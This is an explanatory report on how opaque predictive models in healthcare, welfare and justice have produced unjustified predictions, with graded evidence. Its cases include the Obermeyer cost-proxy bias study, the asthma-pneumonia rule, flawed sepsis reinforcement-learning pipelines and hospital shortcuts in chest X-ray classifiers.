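# When opaque predictive models misled officials and clinicians: the documented cases and what they show

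## What a black-box prediction is and what counts as a documented case

A predictive model is a formula that uses what an organisation knows about a person to estimate something it does not know, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, whether a benefit claim is false, or whether a defendant will be arrested again. Since the 2010s, hospitals, welfare agencies, police forces, courts and parole boards have used these estimates to help decide whom to treat, investigate, detain or release.

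Predictive scoring is much older than the computers that now do it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a parole score from 1928 that added points to a man's risk of violation if he was a "recent immigrant". That was a bad reason, but anyone who looked at the score sheet could see it and object. With many newer models, neither the official nor the person judged has a score sheet to check.

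### From past records to a score

Developers begin with records of people whose outcome somebody has already written down. Each record has two parts. The features are the facts available at the time of the decision, such as age, sex and medical history. The label is the recorded outcome that the model is to predict, such as whether the patient later had a stroke. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give the recipe that most training methods share. From a large family of candidate formulas *f*, a computer looks for the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

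average of loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) over all the records + complexity(*f*)

Here *x* stands for one person's features and *y* for that person's label. The loss measures how far the formula's answer is from the recorded outcome. The second term penalises complex formulas, because a formula flexible enough to fit every chance pattern in the old records will do badly on new people. The chosen formula gives each new person a numerical score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

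A model's formula can include any pattern that reduces error on the training data, whether it reflects a symptom or an accident of record-keeping. Some of these patterns are shortcuts, cues that go with the label in the training data but have no bearing on the condition being judged. Often nobody recorded the outcome that users care about, so developers train the model to predict a proxy label instead, such as medical costs in place of illness or arrests in place of crime. The method also assumes that new people resemble those in the training data. Rudin and Carlson point out that this is almost never exactly true, which is why a model needs external validation, a test on people, places or times that were not used to build it.

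An office routine connects the score to the decision. A nurse gets an alert on a screen, a judge finds a risk band in the case papers, and a fraud team works down a ranked list. Whoever sets the threshold may never meet the people who score above or below it. The official often sees only a colour or the word "high". How much the official may add or overrule varies a good deal, and it matters as much to the outcome as the formula does.

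### Complexity and secrecy

Rudin distinguishes two meanings of "black box". Some models are too complicated for any human to follow. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation, are the usual example. Other models are closed because the company that owns them will not disclose them, and a model can be both complicated and closed.

An outsider can learn more about a complicated model that is open to inspection than about a secret one. With the open model, a researcher knows which features go in and the general form of the calculation, and can probe it with test cases. A secret model may be simple enough to print on a card, but nobody outside the company can run even one test case through it. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of a new arrest. It takes in more than 130 factors, but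 judging from its documentation, she thinks people could understand it if the owner published it. She adds that competitors could easily reconstruct a simple secret model from its outputs, which gives an owner a reason to make it complicated.

An interpretable model, the opposite of a black box, is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each prediction. Rudin argues that such models should replace black boxes wherever the stakes are high. But opacity caused by secrecy calls for a different remedy from opacity caused by complexity. Publishing a model would show how a secret formula works but would do little to explain a neural network with millions of parameters.

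An opaque model can make good predictions, but its opacity can hide unjustified ones, which rest on a pattern that gives no good reason for the prediction in the case at hand. Whether a prediction is justified is separate from whether it comes true. Suppose a clinic happened to book its sickest patients on Tuesdays, and a model trained on its records gives everyone seen on a Tuesday a high risk score. A Tuesday patient may really be very ill, but her score is still unjustified, because the day of the week has nothing to do with her heart. Conversely, if a sound model gives a healthy man of forty a 1% risk of a stroke and he has one the next week, the estimate was still justified, since about one such man in a hundred should have a stroke.

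To find a model's unjustified predictions, somebody has to examine what its score depends on or test it where the accidental pattern does not hold. A list of its mistakes is not enough. The Tuesday model could look excellent for years at the clinic that produced it, until the booking system changed.

### Counting the errors

Sensitivity and specificity are standard measures of a model's mistakes. In an invented example, a model screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a condition. Its sensitivity, the share of people with the condition that it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition that it does not flag, is 90%.

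| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,070 | 8,930 | 10,000 |

The official who receives the flags sees only the first column. Of the 1,070 people flagged, 80 are true cases, so the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, is 7.5%. The model correctly classifies 80% of people with the condition and 90% of people without it, but 9,900 of the 10,000 people don't have the condition, so the 10% it gets wrong amount to 990 false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 had the condition, the same model would produce 800 true flags and 900 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 47%.

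Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. The model in the table is right about 8,990 people, or 89.9%, while a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 9,900, or 99%. Rudin and Carlson make the same point with an imagined cancer test that catches 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. If fewer than one person in a hundred has cancer, declaring everyone healthy is more accurate than using the test, but it is useless because it misses every case.

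Developers often report a different figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model ranks a random true case above a random non-case; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the model in the table gives only a flag or no flag, the probability that a random case is flagged and a random non-case is not is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The two tie with probability 0.26, and ties count half, which adds 0.13 and gives an AUROC of 0.85. A developer could truthfully advertise that figure, but a ward could not work out the 990 false alarms from it, because the AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is or on the chosen threshold.

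Whether 7.5% is a poor result depends on what happens to the other 92.5% of people flagged, who are false alarms. It may be acceptable if each flag takes a nurse two minutes at the bedside, but not if it stops a family's income. In the welfare and police cases, an agency that investigates only the people its model flags can calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because nobody looked for the cases the model missed.

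### How far a case is proven

Articles about algorithmic harm often fail to distinguish three claims: that a prediction was faulty, that someone acted on it, and that someone was harmed. Each claim needs its own evidence, so this report uses four grades to keep them separate.

1. Researchers or auditors found a flaw outside use, for instance in a laboratory test or in old data.
2. Someone measured an error while an organisation was using the model.
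3. Records or testimony show that a decision about a real person followed the faulty output.
4. A court or an official inquiry established the harm.

The grade reflects the strength of the evidence, not the severity of the harm. A flaw that nobody traced beyond the laboratory may have led to deaths, and a secret model may stay at a low grade because outsiders could not test it. The step from the second grade to the third is the hard one, because officials rarely record that they made a decision because of a score. Even when a decision clearly came after the output, the official might have made the same decision without it.

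A much-repeated story from the 2018 California wildfires belongs near the bottom of this scale. Google was showing air-quality readings from the company BreezoMeter in its search results. Rudin writes that the display described the air as "good – ideal air quality for outdoor activities" when several other models rated it dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars, and she concludes that the model put many people in danger. Her source is a *Sacramento Bee* article of 7 August 2018, with a headline describing Google's results as "at odds with reality, some say".

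The air in Sacramento was certainly bad. Ronayne (2018), in *Ack! Distant fires leave California's capital city in a haze*, an Associated Press report, described two weeks of smoke from fires more than 100 miles away. On 8 August the region was on its 13th "Spare the Air" day in a row, the longest run of official warnings since at least 2001. A day camp kept its children indoors with a film, a youth football club had cancelled four practices, and one mother had given up her son's afternoon trips to the park. These people were responding to the smoke and the warnings. Ronayne names nobody who went outside because of a reading on Google, and neither does Rudin. In their later tutorial, Rudin and Carlson more carefully claim only a risk, writing that the reading "easily could have led to unsafe situations for many people".

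The reading may not even have been wrong. Ash on a car is weak evidence against a ground-level reading. An official of the Sacramento air district told CapRadio (2018), the local public radio station, that smoke can be visible overhead without reaching the air people breathe. The disagreement with other models is better evidence of an error. It is also unclear whether a learned model produced the reading. In March 2018, Google's figure for Beijing fell from 187 to 42 in about 20 hours (lower is cleaner). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Air Quality & Pollution Widget Smells Off?* (2018) printed a reply from BreezoMeter, which attributed the change to wind and said that Google's cards showed only the latest figure from the government monitoring station nearest the city centre. If that was still true in August, any error came from an old or badly placed measurement, and the case involves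 no black-box prediction. But Google and BreezoMeter may have changed the arrangement by then.

Google removed its air-quality display that year; 9to5Google, a technology news site, cites a user who dated the loss of the search card to about late August. The timing is suggestive but doesn't establish why Google removed it. At best the case reaches the second grade, an error noticed in use, and the evidence is a newspaper's comparison rather than the systematic measurement that would be needed. The case is more useful as an example of secrecy, because years later outsiders still cannot tell what kind of calculation produced the number.

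### A known rule with grave results

Australia's Robodebt scandal, by contrast, is backed by very strong proof but involved no black box. Robodebt was the public's name for a debt-recovery scheme that the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019. Computers compared the yearly income on a person's tax record with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the two did not match and the person supplied no payslips, the system divided the yearly figure evenly over the 26 fortnights.

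A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose her job, and correctly report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would then treat her benefits as overpaid and demand money back.

In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a class action settlement put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". That official inquiry's finding clearly places the case in the fourth grade.

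Yet the scheme made no predictions. It used division that any official could have done on paper, not a pattern a computer had learned from past cases. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. People inside the government understood the method and its weakness, but the government still sent the letters. Anyone who claims that understanding a model prevents harm has to account for this case.

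A tool can count as a black-box predictor without being a product of machine learning, however. COMPAS counts because it forecasts a person's conduct with a formula its users cannot see, even though, according to Rudin, experts designed it by hand from surveys rather than with a standard learning algorithm. Australia's more recent aged-care assessment tool is a borderline case, and it matters mainly because it left staff so little room to overrule it.

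### Where the cases come from

Nobody keeps a complete register of such failures. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public website to which anyone can submit reports. According to its entry *Incident 22*, Waze, a driving app owned by Google, led drivers into the Skirball fire in 2017 as they tried to escape it. The entry lists Google as the alleged developer and deployer, and motorists as the alleged harmed party. It is based on press reports such as IBTimes' *Waze, Google Maps Send California Residents Straight Into Wildfires* (2017). Short entries like this one show that journalists reported a harm, but to grade the case, a reader has to check the records the journalists used, if there were any.

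The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news coverage, so it also depends on the press. *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, uses examples chosen to teach developers and points to 40 more stories. Agencies write their own entries in official registers, such as the Dutch government's register of algorithms and the records that British departments publish under a national transparency standard. They describe the systems they use but seldom mention the systems' failures.

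Catalogues compiled from press reports favour certain cases. Journalists need a victim willing to talk, a recognisable company, and preferably a document or a lawsuit, and stories in English reach more readers. A wrongful arrest meets most of these conditions, but a patient whom a model ranked slightly too low for a care programme meets none of them and will probably never learn that a score existed. Errors of that sort come to light mainly when researchers obtain a hospital's or an insurer's data. The catalogues therefore cannot give a failure rate, because they don't count the predictions that officials and clinicians used without incident, and they miss an unknown number of failures.

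## Medical models that mistook the care patients received for the care they needed

Hospital records reflect what staff did as well as how ill patients were. A bill shows that somebody provided treatment, and there is a blood result only if a doctor ordered the test. Even death rates depend partly on how hard staff worked to keep people alive. A model trained on these records can pick up patterns in clinicians' behaviour that its users may mistake for facts about patients' health.

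### Medical costs in place of illness

American health systems run care management programmes for people with several serious illnesses. Patients get dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores every patient and picks those who seem to need the help most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

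Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these products in more detail than outsiders usually can. A large academic hospital gave them its patients' scores for 2013 to 2015, the insurance data behind the scores, and the medical records. They also knew which outcome the manufacturer had trained the model to predict. Their main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

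Each year the software calculated a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital's system automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and a request to consider enrolling them.

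The manufacturer had trained the model to predict each patient's total medical costs, using cost as a proxy for illness. This choice was reasonable because sicker people cost more on average, every insurer already holds the figures, and the programme existed partly to save money. The rest of the industry did the same. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

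An accurate cost forecast can misjudge need, as an invented example shows. Suppose a patient's yearly cost is the number of her chronic conditions multiplied by what the health system spends on each. Ann and Beth have the same four conditions. Ann lives near a clinic and keeps every appointment, so the system spends $3,000 on each condition. Beth has no car and cannot take time off work, so she misses half her appointments and the system spends $1,500 on each. Carl has only two conditions and gets to a clinic as easily as Ann. An accurate forecast would put Beth and Carl at the same yearly cost, $6,000, although Beth has twice as many conditions.

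| | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | $3,000 | $12,000 |
| Beth | 4 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Carl | 2 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

If the programme takes everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, Ann gets a place and Beth does not, though they are equally ill. Beth gets the same score as Carl, though she has twice as many conditions. All three forecasts may be exactly right, because Beth will cost $6,000 if she keeps missing appointments. But the forecasts are still unjustified as estimates of need, since having no car is no reason to think someone needs less help.

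Obermeyer and colleagues looked for this pattern by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. If *H* is a patient's illness and *R* the score, a score that measures need equally well in both groups should satisfy

average *H* for Black patients with score *R* = average *H* for White patients with score *R*

at every value of *R*. It did not. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital's system picked people automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Because a count of diagnoses is a crude measure, the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher and their diabetes was worse. They also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia.

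When the researchers compared costs instead of illness, the gap between Black and White patients almost disappeared. Care for Black patients with the median score cost $5,147 in the following year, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the model only against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have judged it fair.

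The two results are consistent because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had less specialist care and inpatient surgery, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest poor transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors as possible causes, but their data cannot separate these causes.

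### How much a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues used the hospital's data to estimate how many places were affected. They simulated replacing a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is the study's most quoted figure, but it overstates what a better model could achieve, because the swap uses the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody could know in advance. A second experiment is a better guide. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of data, changing only the outcome each model was trained to predict. For each model, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

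| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also reduced the group's share of all costs from 16.5% to 12.1%, but that hardly matters to a health system trying to find its sickest patients rather than its most expensive ones.

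The researchers then approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Having the model predict a combination of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. When the study appeared, the improved version was still planned for a later release.

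A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy label. A doctor has to see patients before diagnosing them, so people who rarely reach a clinic may have illnesses missing from their records. Training the model to predict this count brings it closer to the programme's goal, but it may still underestimate the needs of people with the worst access to care.

Judging by the hospital's enrolment records, its doctors corrected only a small part of the error in the scores, although they had each patient's notes. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked people at random from among those with similar scores, and 26.9% if its doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score.

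The case reaches the second evidence grade because the researchers measured the error in scores that a hospital was using. The enrolment figures are group-level evidence for the third grade, but they do not identify anyone who lost a place because of their score, and the researchers did not follow such people to find out whether their health suffered. Customers could have found the fault without inspecting the formula if the manufacturer had told them in one line that the model predicted cost and they had considered who gets expensive care.

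### A correct average with errors in every group

Patient records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released synthetic ones, computer-generated to resemble the originals. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used them to test where the commercial score went wrong and for which patients.

The released data cover 48,784 patient-years, each of which is one person's record for one year. Modenesi and colleagues first converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions, with a curve that could only rise as the score rose. They then trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to sort patients into groups that were alike in whatever predicts illness. The forest used 148 facts from the previous year but not race, sex or the score's own mistakes, and it yielded five groups. On records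 kept apart for testing, the researchers calculated the error for each group *c*:

μ*c* = average of (predicted conditions − observed conditions) in group *c*

Across all the test records, the score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient-year and the data contained 1.36, so there was no detectable average error. But the score was wrong in all five groups. It predicted 0.78 too few conditions for people with high blood pressure and many earlier illnesses, whose records made up a third of the total, and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many for the four healthier groups.

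The overall error is the average of the group errors, weighted by group size, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A group that makes up a third of the records and has an average error of −0.78 contributes −0.26 to the overall error. If the other two thirds are too high by 0.39 on average, they contribute +0.26, and the overall error is zero. But this doesn't help a programme that must choose among patients, because overrating a healthy patient's illness does nothing for a sick patient whose illness the score underrates.

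The correct average is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a rising curve fitted in the usual way matches the average of the data used to fit it. A score converted this way will have almost no overall error on similar records, even if it is far off for particular patients. The group errors are more informative. In a second grouping of the records, the score predicted 4.3 conditions for the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, against 7.7 observed.

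The grouping also helps explain the racial gap. Overall, the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patient-years fell in the high blood pressure group, compared with 33% of White ones, and the score was too low for both races in that group. But within the group, it still underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A health system could reduce the overall gap by correcting the score for its sickest patients of any race, but that alone would leave the gap within the group.

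Modenesi and colleagues also trained two simpler models that differed only in their label. The model that predicted conditions had no detectable error in any group, and its racial gap fell to 0.13. The model that predicted cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, an error that a check on race alone would have missed. These results come from artificial records and a score that the researchers had converted to a use its makers did not intend. By itself the reanalysis is first-grade evidence, though it supports the original finding that the label was at fault.

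### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

Like cost records, death records can understate illness, but they do so when patients get a great deal of care rather than too little. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example, a research project of the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer for them.

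The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they achieved an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results. The team also tried a system that learned rules in plain "if–then" form. It was less accurate, but people could read what it had learned, and one of its rules was this:

HasAsthma(*x*) ⇒ LowerRisk(*x*)

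According to the rule, a pneumonia patient with a history of asthma is less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors know that asthma makes death more likely if the pneumonia is left untreated. The rule matched the data because hospitals usually admitted patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Another reason, according to slides for a talk by Caruana (2017), is that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

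Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people with asthma arrive with pneumonia, all go to intensive care and 5 die. Of 1,000 people without asthma who get ordinary care, 110 die. The records give death rates of 5% and 11%. If the hospital had sent the asthma patients home, perhaps 25 would have died, but no record contains that figure because nobody sent them home. The model estimates

P(death | asthma, the care such patients usually get)

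and an admissions doctor needs to know

P(death | asthma, sent home).

A doctor who used the first number to decide whom to send home would take away the treatment that had made the number low.

The team concluded that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, since it had learned from the same patients. They knew they could fix this by retraining the network without the asthma patients, removing asthma from the features, or changing the recorded outcomes, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else was wrong with it. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, the network might have classed them as safe to send home, and the rule learner might not have produced a rule that revealed the problem.

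The researchers used logistic regression instead. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it. Logistic regression was considerably less accurate than the network on one set of patients, and nobody measured whether the network would have hurt more people than its accuracy would have saved. The researchers could have checked the network for the asthma pattern without examining its internals, by giving it pairs of invented patients who differed only in asthma and comparing its predictions. But this test works only for patterns somebody has already thought of, and the team was worried about the ones they hadn't.

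### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalized additive model. This kind of model estimates the contribution of each feature separately and adds the contributions together:

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here E[*y*] is the probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each *f* is a curve learned from the data that converts one feature, such as age, into points of risk. The link function *g* puts the probability on a scale where points can be added, in this case the logarithm of the odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. To gain accuracy, Caruana and colleagues also allowed terms for pairs of features, *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), each of which a doctor can view as a coloured map. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model could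 be shown in 56 pictures, one for each of the 46 single features and 10 pairs.

The model adds the points and converts the total to a predicted risk of death with the formula 1/(1 + e^−total). The baseline total is about −2.2, a 10% risk. At age 86 the age curve adds 0.35, which raises the total to −1.85 and the risk to 13.6%. If the same patient has asthma and the asthma term is −0.5 (an invented value), the total falls to −2.35 and the risk to 8.7%. A hospital that admitted only patients with a predicted risk above 10% would send this patient home.

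In the additive model, a doctor can find the graph of the asthma term and delete the term, which returns the patient's predicted risk to 13.6%. She can also redraw it, and setting it to +0.5 would make the risk 20.6%. Neither change alters the rest of the model. Deleting the term after training is probably safer than leaving asthma out of the training data, because a model trained without asthma might wrongly link a related feature, such as wheezing, to some of the same reduction in risk.

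The doctor could not determine the right value from the data. To find it, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care from people with asthma, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. An expert who edits the model replaces a number known to be misleading with her own judgement, so the result depends on how good that judgement is.

The additive model with pairwise terms had an AUROC of 0.858 on 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. These figures fit Rudin's case for interpretable models, because the readable model lost no accuracy. But the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this set of patients. Its lead was 0.09 on the other set, and these figures do not show that an additive model would have matched it there.

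The pictures also showed patterns the 1990s team had missed. The model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier and more aggressive care, but they left both terms in the model until somebody could investigate. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds heart disease to these conditions. It also states a belief that the old neural network had learned these patterns too, and that the team did not know because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. If that is right, fixing only the asthma problem would have left other patients at risk, and the team had good reason to reject the network.

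Doctors' habits had also affected other terms in the model. It gave a lower risk to patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, presumably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked healthy. A missing result helps predict risk while doctors keep ordering tests in the same way, but it would stop being useful if a hospital began to test everyone or nobody. The data also contained no heart rates between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero. A reader can see this gap in the model's graph for heart rate, but not in its AUROC.

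Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In slides for another talk, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under ordinary care has good reason to treat asthma as lowering the risk of death, but a doctor deciding whether to provide that care does not.

The case stays at the first grade because researchers found the flaw before anyone used the network to decide on admissions, and no patient came to harm from it. It is among the clearest examples of people catching an error because they could read a model. But they read a different model from the network they were worried about, and they recognised the error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous.

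### Treatment decisions paired with later measurements

A model can also infer the wrong order of events from medical records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection that doctors have to treat quickly. Some hospitals use software that warns of it, such as the sepsis model from the medical records company Epic. Over the past decade, researchers have also tried to build software that recommends treatment.

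Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a rule for choosing a series of actions. A chess program, for example, observes the board before each move. For sepsis, researchers apply the method to old hospital records. They divide each patient's stay into windows of equal length, usually four hours, as Sun and Tang report in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. For each window they record a state (a summary of the patient's condition) and an action (the treatment the patient received). The program then searches for the action associated with the best outcomes in each state.

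In *Off by a Beat*, Tang, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a mistake in the way many studies pair a patient's state with the treatment given. According to Emory University, where Tang works, software can summarise a window of time only after it has ended, but a doctor chooses the treatment at the start or partway through. The recorded state therefore contains measurements from after the decision, including the effects of the treatment.

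In a hypothetical case, a patient has dangerously low blood pressure, and the doctors want a mean pressure of at least 65 mmHg.

| Time | Event | Mean blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | First window begins | 58 |
| 09:00 | Doctor sees the low pressure and starts a full dose of a drug to raise it | 58 |
| 10:00 | Drug takes effect | 72 |
| 11:00 | Pressure continues to rise | 76 |
| 12:00 | First window ends; software averages its four readings | 66 (average) |
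| 12:00 to 16:00 | Doctor halves the dose | |

The faulty method pairs the state "66" with the action "full dose" because both belong to the window from 08:00 to 12:00. But the doctor gave the full dose because the pressure was 58. A program that learns from many such pairs may recommend a full dose at 66, when the patient has already recovered and needs less. The method can also pair low pressure with no treatment, if a patient's pressure collapses late in a window in which nobody had a reason to give the drug.

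Tang and colleagues correct the mistake by moving the actions back one step. This pairs the summary of 08:00 to 12:00 with the treatment from 12:00 to 16:00, which a doctor could decide after seeing that summary. In the example, "66" is paired with "half dose".

According to Emory University, 80% of the sepsis-treatment papers the team examined used the faulty method, and Tang includes his own earlier work among them. In simulations built on real clinical data, a program with the flaw recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. It did not change the death rate, but it could have harmed some patients and helped others. After the correction, simulated mortality fell by 8–10%, though Emory does not specify whether this means percentage points or a share of the original rate.

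Ordinary testing does not expose the flaw. Researchers usually divide the test records into the same time windows as the training records, so the program has the same access to later events in both and scores well. Emory quotes Tang as saying that the results "look great on paper but will fail in practice". A related study, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about a different fault, using a simulated trial. Doctors make decisions at irregular intervals, and programs trained on records forced into a fixed schedule perform badly when the schedule varies. Tests on old records with the same fixed schedule cannot detect this weakness, and the study warns that falsely good results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

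Both findings belong at the first grade because they concern research models and simulated patients. Emory's account describes only what would happen if hospitals adopted the flawed systems. A simple model could have made the same mistake, because the fault lay in the data table that researchers prepared before training. To find it, someone had to check, for each row, what the doctor could have known at the time.

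## Medical image models that relied on irrelevant cues

The models in the previous section learned from tables with named columns, so a doctor could at least ask why asthma or cost was included. Images have no such columns, and a neural network learns whatever pixel patterns go with the diagnosis. Besides the lungs, a chest X-ray shows tubes and wires, the letter that marks the patient's left or right side, and faint traces of the scanner and its software, any of which the network can use as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

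### How a classifier learns to recognise the hospital

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays. Hospital A treats very ill inpatients, 340 of whom have pneumonia. Hospital B sees mostly outpatients, and only 10 have it. Staff at A mark the patient's side with a metal letter that appears in the corner of the X-ray, while B's software adds the letter to the image.

During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the network's millions of internal numbers to reduce the loss. Pneumonia varies from patient to patient and can be faint, but the metal letter looks almost the same in every image from hospital A. Raising the score whenever the letter appears therefore reduces the loss quickly, even if the network is never given the name of the hospital that took the image.

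A network that learned only this would apply the rule "hospital A means disease":

| | Flagged (hospital A) | Not flagged (hospital B) |
|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia | 340 | 10 |
| Does not have it | 660 | 990 |

The rule flags every patient at hospital A and none at hospital B. It finds 340 of the 350 pneumonia cases (97% sensitivity) and correctly clears 990 of the 1,650 people without pneumonia (60% specificity), with an AUROC of 0.79. It uses no image data from the lungs, and it is useless to both hospitals because it gives the same result for every patient within each one.

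Real networks usually combine such a cue with some genuine signs of disease. The best possible prediction for these 2,000 images follows from Bayes' rule:

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

The odds of pneumonia are 340 to 660 at A, or about 0.52, and 10 to 990 at B, or about 0.01. If a hazy patch is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it, a patient with that patch has a 61% chance of pneumonia at A and a 3% chance at B. Those figures are correct for A and B, but if hospital C uses metal letters like A and has as little pneumonia as B, the network will estimate a 61% chance for a patient there with the same patch, when the correct figure is 3%. Testing the network on new images from A and B cannot reveal this error, because the letter is as informative in those images as in the training data.

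### Pneumonia across three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found this pattern in real hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled as present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. They rebuilt CheXNet, an X-ray classifier, trained it on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images, and tested it on patients who were not in the training data.

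| Model | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai | Both together | 0.931 |
| Same network | Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| Same network | NIH only | 0.733 |
| Same network | Indiana | 0.815 |
| Ranking by each hospital's pneumonia rate, ignoring the image | Both together | 0.861 |

The network was much worse at telling sick from healthy patients within either hospital, which is what a doctor there needs, than across the two combined. Much of the 0.931 in the top line came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and the last line shows the score from that ranking alone. A developer who reported only the top line would have appeared to have an excellent result.

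External validation in Indiana raised the suspicion that the network was using a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues ran an experiment. They drew sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but changing how the cases were divided. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The effect of this imbalance is stronger evidence than the original drop in performance, which other differences between hospitals could have caused.

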